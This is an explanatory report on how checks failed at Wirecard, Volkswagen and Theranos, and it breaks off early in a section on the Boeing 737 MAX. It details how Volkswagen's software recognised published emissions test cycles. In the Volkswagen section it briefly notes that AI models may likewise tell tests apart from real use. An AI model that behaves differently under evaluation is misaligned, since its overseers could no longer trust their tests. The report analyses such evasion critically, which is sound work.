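KPMG investigated from 31 October 2019 to late April 2020. Unlike an ordinary audit team, its investigators set out to trace payments back to their origin. They could not compel anyone to cooperate. Wirecard supplied some documents months late and others not at all, and it repeatedly postponed interviews with important staff. Almost all the documents it supplied were electronic copies that the investigators could not authenticate. The management board said it took no minutes of its meetings. A trustee resigned soon after the audit began and then refused to cooperate, according to The Finanser's *Wirecard versus The Financial Times* (2020), and bank records for €1 billion of payments were missing.

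KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the partners' revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. The partners had not provided their contracts with the shops, and no one had provided statements for the trustee accounts. KPMG had seen the partners' balance confirmations and screenshots that EY had accepted, but found them insufficient for a forensic investigation.

Wirecard gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, from a system that the company now ran itself. KPMG's unfinished analysis had found no material difference between the records and the accounts, and no strong reason to doubt that the records were genuine. The judges in the later criminal trial have said they found no sign that the partner business existed. If they are right, the records described payments that never happened, and their agreement with the accounts meant very little because both came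 from Wirecard.

In a stock exchange announcement on 28 April, Wirecard (2020) told investors that KPMG had not identified "incriminating evidence" of balance sheet forgery. The statement was technically defensible but badly misleading, and the share price fell by about a quarter once investors could read the report. In *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard then argued that the revenue had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". It was using EY's earlier approval of the accounts to answer doubts about whether EY should have approved them.

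In early June BaFin filed a complaint against Wirecard's managers over the company's announcements, and prosecutors searched its offices. Two weeks later, EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. KPMG's report had made it hard for EY to accept another letter from a trustee, although the report had not proved a fraud.

### BaFin and the private accounting panel

Germany split the supervision of company accounts between two bodies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private association funded by a levy on listed companies, examined accounts first. Cooperation was voluntary, and FREP could not search offices or seize records. BaFin had legal powers but was supposed to step in only if a company refused to cooperate or BaFin had serious doubts about FREP's work. BaFin also directly regulated Wirecard's banking subsidiary, but not the parent, which it had classified as a technology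 company.

BaFin asked FREP in February 2019 to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. FREP reportedly gave most of the work to one employee and had not finished 16 months later. While BaFin waited for the result, nobody with the power to seize documents was examining the accounts, though both bodies could say they had followed the rules.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators in the European Union, reviewed BaFin and FREP at the European Commission's request. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that they had different ideas of who was responsible when a company's accounts might be fraudulent. FREP had not adequately examined the press allegations or the most important parts of the business. BaFin could not assess FREP's examinations thoroughly enough to judge whether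 to take over. Strict confidentiality rules may have kept the two from sharing relevant information, and BaFin's own teams did not always coordinate, according to EU Reporter's account of the review.

ESMA also questioned BaFin's independence. BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, which increased the risk of political influence, and it knew too little about its employees' shareholdings. In January 2021 BaFin reported one of its own staff to prosecutors for suspected insider trading in products linked to Wirecard.

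ESMA's review did not cover how BaFin responded to the newspaper articles. BETTER FINANCE (2020), a group that represents investors, called this unfortunate, since the FT had published detailed warnings well before the collapse. ESMA was also poorly placed to judge the short-selling ban because it had issued a favourable opinion on the ban in 2019.

A committee of inquiry in the Bundestag, the German parliament, investigated the case further between October 2020 and June 2021. It heard how Wirecard's side had passed the extortion story to prosecutors, who passed it to BaFin. It also questioned Angela Merkel, who as chancellor had raised Wirecard's plans with Chinese leaders in September 2019, after the FT's main articles about Singapore. The committee's final report criticised EY and the supervisors. With an election due within months, three opposition parties added their own opinion, which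 put more of the blame on the government.

The committee had an experienced accountant examine EY's working papers. He could not understand how EY had approved the 2016 accounts without qualification based on them, and he spoke of serious failings, according to a court judgment printed in WPK Magazin (2026), the journal of the German auditors' professional body. This is stronger evidence against EY than the collapse alone, because he judged the firm on papers it had at the time.

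### Penalties and reforms

The German government replaced the president of BaFin, the country's financial regulator, in 2021. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY, Wirecard's auditor, €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. The fine was trivial for a firm of EY's size, and the ban probably cost it more. The regulator also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000.

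The Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act took effect in July 2021. It ended FREP's role from the start of 2022 and gave BaFin sole responsibility for examining listed companies' accounts, with stronger powers to search premises, seize documents and question third parties. BaFin staff may no longer trade shares in companies BaFin supervises. Listed companies must change audit firms after ten years and have an audit committee, which Wirecard lacked until 2019. The act also raised the limits on auditors' liability to clients for negligence, with no limit for gross negligence at a listed company.

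These changes directly address the gap between FREP and BaFin. They do less about whom the regulator chooses to suspect, since BaFin already had the FT's articles in 2019 and could have told FREP that it doubted the accounts.

### Braun's defence and the claims against EY

Markus Braun, Wirecard's chief executive from 2002 to 2020, has been in custody since July 2020. His trial in Munich opened in December 2022 and has run for more than 300 hearing days, according to the news agency dpa's *Wirecard* (2026). His two co-defendants are the former chief accountant and Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai subsidiary and is now the main prosecution witness. Marsalek disappeared in June 2020 and is thought to be in Russia.

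Braun says he is innocent. He says the partner business was real and that Marsalek and others diverted its profits without telling him. The presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called this theory "speculation" in September 2026 and said that extensive investigation had found nothing to support it, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports. The court also warned Braun that it could confiscate almost €39 million if it convicts him.

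Bellenhaus has an interest in a lighter sentence, so his word alone should not decide the matter. Braun kept most of his fortune in Wirecard shares, which fits his claim that he believed in the company but also gave him a strong motive to keep the price up. He has since said he regrets how he dealt with Marsalek, according to ntv's *Ex-Wirecard-Chef Braun bereut seinen Umgang mit Marsalek* (2026). The court plans to rule on 14 January 2027, and Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported on 3 December that the prosecutors had yet to say what sentences they want. Whichever account the court accepts, a reply from the banks would have shown that the money was not in the trustee accounts.

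Investors are still trying to recover their losses from EY. A Bavarian court had combined the common questions from thousands of lawsuits into one test case, but ruled in February 2025 that claims against an auditor did not belong in it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, upheld that ruling in October 2026, Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports. Neither court decided whether EY owes anyone money. Investors' lawyers welcomed the decision because they can now resume suspended individual suits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). Each investor may have to prove the case separately, however.

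Wirecard's insolvency administrator first demanded access to EY's audit files in September 2020. EY resisted until the Federal Court of Justice ruled largely in the administrator's favour, as heise online's *Wirecard scandal* describes. About 50,000 shareholders have also claimed €8.5 billion from Wirecard's remaining assets, which are worth €650 million according to Fiedler's *BGH* (2025). The court ruled in November 2025 that ordinary creditors must be paid first, so the shareholders will probably get nothing from those assets.

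## Volkswagen's emissions software

Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about 585,000 Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesel cars in the United States with software that weakened their pollution controls in ordinary driving. It later said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. The company admitted the deception to American regulators on 3 September 2015 and pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017.

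Volkswagen's engineers knew in advance exactly what the regulators' emissions test would look like, and they built cars that could detect it. This let them mislead the regulators who approved the cars, even though the regulators had exhaust measurements, which ought to be much harder to fake than the letters and screenshots that Wirecard's auditor had accepted as evidence of money in a bank.

Much of the detail comes from a statement of facts that Volkswagen and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed on as part of the company's guilty plea. Volkswagen may not contradict the statement in public, so it is strong evidence of what the company did. However, lawyers on both sides negotiated the text, which identifies managers only by letter and attributes the scheme to employees below the management board.

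### A published test and a strict limit

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces federal emission limits for cars in the United States, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) enforces California's, which are at least as strict. A manufacturer needs a new certificate for each model year. To apply, it submits its own test results and a description of the emission controls.

For the test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds. The main American city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. Regulators publish the cycle so that every company faces the same test and anyone can repeat it, which means manufacturers also know in advance how the car will be driven.

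Volkswagen struggled to limit its diesels' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The US federal standard allowed 0.07 grams per mile, about a quarter of what European rules allowed. Engineers can reduce these gases by feeding some exhaust back into the engine, but the engine then produces more soot, which clogs the filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. Injecting a urea solution into the exhaust also works well, but the car has to carry the fluid. Audi's engineers reduced the dose on the road so that their larger diesels could have a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer intervals between services.

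A defeat device is hardware or software that makes emission controls work less well in normal driving than in the official test. American law allows some exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage, but the manufacturer must disclose and justify every function that adjusts the controls. Volkswagen did not disclose that its software detected the test or how this affected the emission controls.

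According to the statement of facts, managers in engine development realised around 2006 that they could not build a diesel that would both meet the American limit and attract enough buyers. Their engineers borrowed the idea for the software from Audi. In May 2006, one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was "pure" cycle-beating and could not be used in that form in the United States. That autumn, others raised objections with the head of their department, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

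### How the car recognised a test

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the software made its decision. They studied the engine control unit, a small computer that Bosch supplied to Volkswagen and other carmakers. They took apart its programs and read Bosch technical documents from websites for people who modify their cars. The researchers found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the unit's code, though carmakers did set the values that adapted it to each model.

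The function that detected emissions tests had the harmless-sounding name "customer-specific acoustic condition". When the engine started, the function checked that temperatures and air pressure were within a range so wide that almost any journey would qualify. It then treated the journey as a test unless it found evidence to the contrary, mainly by comparing the distance travelled with the time elapsed.

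The software compared the distance a car had travelled over time with stored profiles. Suppose a profile puts the car at 5 km after ten minutes, with a margin of 0.2 km either way. If the car has covered only 3 km by then, the software rules out that profile for the rest of the journey. Some versions stored ten profiles, several of which closely matched official test cycles in the United States or Europe. Once the software had ruled out every profile, the engine switched to its road settings.

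Volkswagen's software could tolerate mistaking ordinary driving for an emissions test, because the car would merely run cleaner than necessary. It only had to avoid mistaking a test for ordinary driving, which would make the car fail. Having to avoid only one kind of error makes such software much easier to write. Regulators of AI face a related problem with models that can distinguish tests from real use.

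In 2012, parts began to fail in some American customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road and straining their exhaust systems. They explained this to two senior managers, each of whom told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate the software. The engineers then made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. In the version that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second counted as evidence against a test. Some employees objected again, but a senior manager authorised the function in April 2013. Volkswagen later installed it in customers' cars during maintenance and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

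To find out how widely Volkswagen had used the software, the researchers wrote a program that searches engine code for comparisons between a journey and a pair of time-and-distance curves. They ran it on 963 versions of the code, mostly from Volkswagen's website for repair shops, and it was able to analyse 924. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, and 333 of those had at least one profile switched on. In 247 versions, the researchers confirmed that the detection function changed the settings for recirculating exhaust. The sample was not random, so we can't use these figures to estimate the share of Volkswagen's cars that had a defeat device.

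The search took less than two minutes per version on average, far less than a laboratory test. But it could find only the type of defeat device that the researchers already knew about. They found by hand that the software of a Fiat 500X cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of a standard test. That software used only a timer, so a search for curves would have missed it. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test. Regulators could catch a good deal of cheating by searching code this way, but they would need access to the code and some idea of what to look for.

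### Three cars on the road in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how diesels sold in the United States performed outside the laboratory. The team had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

The researchers rented or borrowed a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They fitted each car with portable equipment that sampled its exhaust on the road, then drove set routes through Californian cities, on motorways and in the hills. They also drove the Passat almost 4,000 km between California and Washington State. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, the two Volkswagens were also tested on rollers at CARB's laboratory.

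Both Volkswagens passed the laboratory test on rollers. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that on the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed within the limit except on steep climbs. Its results made it hard to blame the equipment or to argue that no diesel could meet the standard outside a laboratory.

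Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) did not accuse anyone of cheating when they published the results that May, and a fault in the cars could have explained the gap they had measured. They had also tested only three cars, too few to estimate emissions across the American fleet. But they could run the test without Volkswagen's cooperation, and the company's engineers had no chance to prepare for it.

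Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, later said that luck had played a major role and that CARB had "carried the torch". The university could not make Volkswagen explain the difference, but CARB could test more cars, demand answers and withhold permission to sell.

### Volkswagen's explanations and the failed recall

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and formed a task force. Senior managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In April, a presentation to one senior manager set out the fines the company could face if regulators discovered the software. In October, Volkswagen employees gave CARB false explanations for the results, including driving patterns and technical faults.

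That December, Volkswagen proposed a recall of nearly 500,000 cars for a software update, which it said would solve the problem. In May 2015 CARB engineers began testing an updated car in the laboratory and on the road, and found that emissions were lower but still well above the limit. When they repeated one part of the standard test cycle over and over in the laboratory, emissions rose as the test went on. This should not have happened if the car cleaned its exhaust consistently, but it might if the car recognised only the usual test sequence.

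CARB shared its results with Volkswagen in July. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the two regulators then made clear that they would not certify the company's 2016 diesels until it could explain the emissions. Volkswagen had benefited from delay because it kept selling cars while its engineers invented explanations, but it could not sell the new models without certificates. The regulators could withhold approval without proving that a defeat device existed. The company had to satisfy them that its cars complied, and it had no plausible explanations left.

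On 18 August, senior managers approved a script for continuing to deceive CARB at a meeting the next day. One employee ignored his instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted using a defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

The threat to withhold approval had been much less effective when CARB relied on the company's word. In January 2015 it refused to certify the 2016 models with Audi's 3-litre engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. When the EPA accused the company over these engines in November, Volkswagen publicly denied it. Audi admitted 17 days later that the engines contained undisclosed functions, one of which met the legal definition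 of a defeat device.

Volkswagen employees had meanwhile begun destroying evidence. In late August 2015 an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check what material they had. Several took this as a hint to delete it. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

### Why European authorities did not pursue the gap

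Europe had more diesel cars than the United States and more evidence that they polluted too much. A European Parliament committee of inquiry reported in 2017 that the European Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2004 or 2005 that diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission's research centre had confirmed this with portable equipment by 2011. Yet the committee found that no authority in the European Union had looked for defeat devices before September 2015. Officials generally blamed the gap on an undemanding laboratory test. The test was part of the problem, but blaming it also gave them a convenient reason not to investigate further.

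ICCT (2014) assembled data from 15 diesel cars over 97 journeys and estimated that they emitted on average about seven times the newest European limit. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a Commission-run group that was already preparing a road test, so the authorities did not lack measurements. The parliamentary committee blamed the Commission for moving too slowly and member states for failing to enforce the ban on defeat devices, and some governments had resisted stricter tests in order to protect their carmakers.

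Europe and the United States differed more in how they enforced the ban on defeat devices than in what the ban allowed. ICCT (2016) found its exceptions effectively identical in both places. But American regulators required manufacturers to list and justify each function that altered the emission controls, while European authorities had no equivalent list to check. Penalties also differed.

European authorities also repeated fewer tests. According to ICCT (2015), the US regulator ran its own confirmatory tests on about 15% of vehicles and could demand cars straight from the assembly line. European authorities ran no confirmatory tests before approval. Only some countries checked cars already on the road, and a bad result had no legal consequences. A manufacturer could choose which country's authority would approve its car for the whole European Union, and it paid the laboratory that witnessed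 the tests, much as companies pay their own auditors.

After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the limit that they had met in the laboratory, by a factor of more than six on average, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The results do not show that all of these models had software like Volkswagen's. Many manufacturers openly said that their cars reduced emission controls in some conditions, such as cold weather, and argued that this was necessary to protect the engine. In 2020, the European Court of Justice ruled that the legal exception for protecting the engine did not cover ordinary wear and clogging.

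### Moving the test onto the road

From September 2017 the European Union required new types of diesel car to pass a test on public roads with portable equipment, and two years later it extended the rule to nearly all new cars. A European Commission group had been working on the test before the Volkswagen case, but the scandal made it politically harder to delay. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and regulators later lowered this to about 1.5 times.

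Road testing appears to have reduced emissions. Researchers who measured the exhaust of passing cars with roadside sensors have generally found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones. Manufacturers also fitted better equipment in those years, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the test. However, they had little reason to pay for that equipment, or to run it at full strength on the road, when they only had to pass a laboratory test.

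A road test is harder for a car to recognise because traffic, hills and weather vary. It is still somewhat predictable, since the rules limit the temperature, altitude and driving style that count, and a car may pollute more outside those limits. The EPA took a cheaper step in September 2015, when it told manufacturers that it might test their cars with unannounced driving patterns. Manufacturers could not program cars to recognise these patterns in advance, the way they could with published test cycles.

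### What courts have decided about the managers

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States and the company's American customers, obstructing justice, and importing cars using false statements (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*, 2017). It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and to spend three years under an independent monitor.

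Prosecutors have had less success against individuals than against the company. A US grand jury indicted six executives and employees over the scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Authorities arrested one of them, Oliver Schmidt, while he was visiting the United States. He pleaded guilty and received a seven-year sentence. James Liang, an engineer charged separately, also pleaded guilty and went to prison. Most of the others stayed in Germany, which generally does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so the American charges against them remain allegations.

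A Munich court convicted Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, of fraud in 2023. He had confessed to letting sales continue when he had reason to suspect that the cars were illegal, and received a suspended sentence. In 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and employees of fraud after a trial that lasted almost four years. It sentenced two to several years in prison and gave the other two suspended sentences. Those judgments are under appeal, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026). The same court opened its fifth large trial over the affair on 24 November 2026. Prosecutors accuse six more former managers and employees of offences that include failing to stop production and sales although they knew about the software. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, and the defendants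 are presumed innocent.

Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive from 2007, resigned within days of the EPA's announcement. American and German prosecutors have charged him with fraud, and he denies wrongdoing. Volkswagen's own lawyers concluded in 2021 that he had breached his duties by failing to investigate promptly and fully after 27 July 2015, when employees briefed senior managers about the trouble in the United States. They accused him of negligence, which is much less serious than designing or approving the scheme. His German trial opened in September 2024 but stopped within weeks, after he had an accident. The court suspended the case in 2025 because of his health, without reaching a verdict.

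## Theranos and its laboratory inspectors

Theranos was a Californian company that said it could run almost any blood test on a few drops from a fingertip, more accurately and cheaply than a conventional laboratory. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 and ran it with Ramesh Balwani, its president from 2009 and for years her romantic partner. In September 2013 it began testing patients who gave blood at Walgreens pharmacies. By 2014 it was worth $9 billion on paper, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

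Regulators had at least measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's cars, but The Verge (2015) found that no federal official examined Theranos's blood-testing device from the Walgreens launch until August 2015. Theranos also avoided most of the financial checks that Enron and Wirecard had to defeat, because it never listed its shares.

Much of the evidence comes from the separate criminal trials of Holmes and Balwani. The appeals court summarised it in an opinion that appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix* (2026). The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023) gives more detail, with references to the trial record, but presents the prosecution's side. The SEC's civil complaint against Balwani (2018) contains allegations that no court had tested when the agency filed it.

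### Which machines tested the blood

Theranos used one device of its own on patients' samples, the Edison. It could perform only immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a substance, and it handled one sample at a time. Holmes and Balwani had promised Walgreens a more capable machine, the miniLab, by the end of 2010. It was still not ready in the summer of 2013, so they told engineers to modify commercial analysers, which normally need blood from a vein, to work with fingertip samples. The SEC describes how Theranos covered a menu of more than 200 tests:

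| Equipment | Tests it ran for patients |
|---|---|
| miniLab | None |
| Edison | 12 at most |
| Modified commercial analysers | About 50 to 60 |
| Ordinary commercial analysers, or outside laboratories | More than 100 |

Using commercial analysers was not wrong in itself, but investors thought they were paying for a company that had replaced them. Holmes told *Fortune* in 2014 that Theranos bought no analysers from anyone else. Investors and other important guests gave blood in a room with an Edison or a miniLab and believed that the device was testing their sample. According to trial witnesses, it was running a "null protocol" while staff took some of the samples to commercial machines. The SEC alleges that Balwani also had laboratory staff use code names for those machines so that other employees would not know about them.

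According to a trial report copied by techyes (2021), Holmes said at her trial that she had kept quiet about the commercial machines to protect trade secrets, and the prosecution did not answer this convincingly. A company may well want to hide how it has modified a machine, but it can do that without telling a magazine that it doesn't buy any.

### Two regulators and the gap between them

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including blood tests that a manufacturer sells to laboratories. A laboratory-developed test is one that a laboratory designs and uses only on its own premises. The FDA said it had authority over these tests too, but for decades it generally chose not to require approval for them. Many were simple variations on established methods, made by hospital laboratories for their own patients. The FDA tried to end this policy with a rule in 2024, but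 a federal court struck the rule down in 2025.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees the laboratories themselves, under a 1988 law known as CLIA. Its inspectors, or state inspectors acting for it, look at staff qualifications, written procedures and quality records. They do not check whether a company's advertisements or statements to investors are true. A laboratory could therefore start using a new kind of device without FDA review, and CMS would mainly examine how the laboratory was run.

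Theranos arranged its business to fit this gap. In 2011, Walgreens executives worried that Theranos might need FDA approval to put its machines in shops. The two companies then agreed that Theranos would first carry samples from the shops to its own laboratories, and put machines in the shops only after it had approval.

The FDA did not accept that this made the tests laboratory-developed. According to the SEC, FDA officials told Holmes and Balwani in late 2013 and throughout 2014 that the device and tests needed clearance or approval. Holmes and Balwani agreed to submit the technology for review, but told investors they were doing so voluntarily. G2 Intelligence reports that the FDA also considered the "nanotainer", the small tube that held the fingertip blood, a separate medical device. The FDA's early view was sound, but Theranos kept testing patients while the two sides corresponded.

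### What the inspectors saw in 2013

Theranos kept its Edisons in a room called Normandy. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director from April 2013 to November 2014, testified that Balwani let nobody enter or leave the room on days regulators visited. Before an inspection in December 2013, Holmes emailed about the inspectors' path through the building, and an employee replied that staff would cover the bulletin boards with paper. The inspectors found only minor deficiencies. Prosecutors say the route took them past only commercial machines.

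Holmes's lawyer said these precautions protected trade secrets. According to the Mountain View Voice, Rosendorff replied, "Who would pin trade secrets to a bulletin board?" But he agreed that he had hidden nothing himself and would have shown the inspectors Normandy if they had asked. This suggests that the concealment was fairly flimsy and worked mainly because the inspectors did not know there was another room to ask about.

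Proficiency testing should have caught the problem without an inspector entering the room. An outside programme sends a laboratory samples without revealing their contents, and the laboratory must test them as it would a patient's blood. Mark Pandori, a later director of the laboratory, testified that Theranos ran these samples on commercial machines while it ran patients' samples on its own machines. Like Volkswagen's emissions tests, the programme therefore did not measure performance in normal use. When staff ran the same tests on both kinds of machine, the results differed considerably.

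Testing programmes usually compare a laboratory with others that use the same machine, which was a real difficulty for Theranos because no other laboratory had its Edison. But CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company, describes how Theranos handled a similar problem with a commercial analyser. In one round of testing in 2014, Theranos said it had no comparable laboratories for its troponin test, which helps to diagnose heart attacks. CMS replied that Theranos should have compared itself with all the participants, and by that standard four of its five results were unacceptable.

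Federal rules make the laboratory director responsible for the quality of the tests. Rosendorff resigned as director after concluding that managers cared more about publicity and fundraising than about patients. Theranos replaced him with Sunil Dhawan, Balwani's dermatologist. Dhawan visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours for the company over the year, so the director's job went almost entirely undone.

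### Investors without an audit

American law does not generally require a private company to have its accounts audited. According to the blog Prison Professors, Theranos's financial controller, Danise Yam, testified that the company went years without an audit, which she considered unusual for a private company of its kind. A blog is weak evidence of what a witness said, but the SEC's description of the binders Theranos sent to investors supports the claim. The binders contained financial projections, press articles, company documents and reports of drug company trials, and the SEC does not mention audited accounts. Investors in 2013 and 2014 therefore probably had none.

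An auditor could have found the financial deception without understanding blood chemistry. Holmes told one investment fund in December 2013 that Theranos had earned more than $200 million from the military and drug companies. The true figure was about $10 million, and the company had no revenue in 2012 or 2013. In October 2014 it was telling investors to expect revenue of $120 million to $140 million for that year, while a firm it had hired to value its shares was assuming about $1 million.

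Some investors did ask questions. The same fund sent two pages of them and received false answers. Another investor, Daniel Mosley, wrote that the most extensive evidence for the technology was a report by the drug company Pfizer, but Pfizer had neither written nor endorsed it. Holmes admitted at trial that she had added drug companies' logos to reports that Theranos had written. She had sent the same reports to Walgreens in 2010, and Theranos's partnership with Walgreens in turn reassured investors.

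The board could not easily restrain Holmes either. Its members included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and a retired general, James Mattis. It had a few doctors but little experience of running a clinical laboratory. Balwani was also a member for part of the period, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Holmes held a majority of the shareholders' votes, which she gave up only in the settlement that the SEC announced in *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). Directors who wanted to remove her would in effect have needed her consent, because she could have replaced them first.

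Theranos was not legally required to have an audit committee either. Its shares did not trade publicly, so short sellers like those who investigated Wirecard could not profit from exposing it. The law against defrauding investors did apply, but the SEC did not bring its case until March 2018, when most of the investors' money was gone.

### Cheung, Shultz and the *Wall Street Journal*

Erika Cheung joined Theranos straight from university and ran patients' samples on the Edison from October 2013 to April 2014. Before each batch, she had to test a sample of known concentration. If the result fell outside an acceptable range, staff could not use the machine for patients. She testified that about a quarter of these checks failed, across many different tests. Switching to another Edison did not help, which suggested that the fault was in the design rather than in one machine.

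Tyler Shultz, Cheung's colleague and George Shultz's grandson, took similar concerns directly to Holmes in early 2014. Dark Daily reports that he also wrote to New York's regulators under an alias. He and Cheung left that spring. Theranos kept using the Edison for more than a year afterward.

In spring 2015, Holmes and Balwani learned that John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, was investigating the company. By May they had identified Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff as likely sources, and Holmes tried to silence them by threatening to sue. She later admitted she had been "aggressive" and said she regretted it. She also tried to stop the article, but the *Journal* published it on 15 October, even though Rupert Murdoch, whose company owns the newspaper, had invested in Theranos. The article reported that the device had severe limitations and that Theranos did most of its testing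 on other companies' machines.

Carreyrou has said that he depended on the whistleblowers, and employees often detect fraud in larger samples of cases too. But Shultz's complaint to Holmes achieved nothing. The former employees had more effect once they took what they knew to people Holmes could not fire or outvote.

### The inspection that closed the laboratory

Cheung also complained to CMS in September 2015 and later told a jury why, as Dark Daily describes. CMS inspectors arrived unannounced that month, a few weeks after a surprise visit by the FDA. CMS called the inspection a "recertification and complaint survey", so a routine visit was due anyway, but this time the inspectors had been told what to look for. They finished on site on 20 November and received the last important information from the company in December.

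In January 2016 CMS reported that the laboratory failed five of the main conditions for its certificate. It had sent out patients' results after quality checks had failed, and had no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014. CMS also found "immediate jeopardy" to patients in haematology, which covers blood cells and clotting. Only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories had deficiencies in that field, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. The Edison could run only immunoassays, so the most serious finding concerned tests on other equipment, and the problem was a badly run laboratory as well as an unreliable device.

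Theranos said publicly that the jeopardy finding applied to one area and not to the whole laboratory, KQED reports. This was true. But in its formal reply to CMS, the company repeatedly asserted, without giving a basis, that it expected no effect on patients, and it cited documents that CMS could not find in the submission. On 18 March CMS rejected the reply as not credible and proposed sanctions. These included revoking the laboratory's licence and barring Holmes and Balwani from the industry for two years, according to Dark Daily (2016).

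Kingshuk Das, whom Holmes had hired as the new laboratory director, reviewed the Edison's records to answer CMS. He found that the device had reported results for women on a prostate test that should detect something only in men. Holmes blamed poor laboratory practice, but Das concluded that the machine had never worked properly. In March 2016 Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 results the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015. It closed its clinical laboratory later that year and dissolved in 2018.

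About six months after arriving, CMS obtained an admission that investors and partners had failed to get in three years of questioning. CMS could enter without permission, demand records and take away the licence, so evasive answers made the company's position worse. KPMG had no such powers at Wirecard. Inspectors had also had a right of entry in 2013, but it became useful once former employees had told them where the problems were.

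Nobody can now establish how many patients received wrong results. When a grand jury demanded a working copy of the laboratory's database, Theranos supplied one that investigators could not open, and dismantled the original system four days later. The trial judge attributed the loss of the data to deliberate acts by people including Theranos's lawyers.

### Verdicts and appeals

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of fraud against particular investors. It acquitted her on the four remaining counts concerning patients and could not agree on three other investor counts. Another jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, including those concerning patients. He had run the laboratory's operations, and the evidence tied him more closely than Holmes to the false results and the advertisements. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison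 and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million.

In February 2025, a unanimous federal appeals panel upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order in an opinion by Judge Nguyen (*USA v. Holmes*, 2025). The judges agreed with the defendants that former laboratory directors had given some expert opinions without the usual scrutiny, but found the error harmless because so much other evidence supported the verdicts. The court refused to rehear the case that December, and the Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*).

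ABC News reported in January that Holmes had asked the Trump administration to shorten her sentence (*Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). In September, Faheid (2026) reported in *ABC* that she had approval to move to a halfway house in 2027.

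## Boeing, the FAA and the approval of MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an airliner that regulators first approved in 1967, entered service in May 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings, and flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

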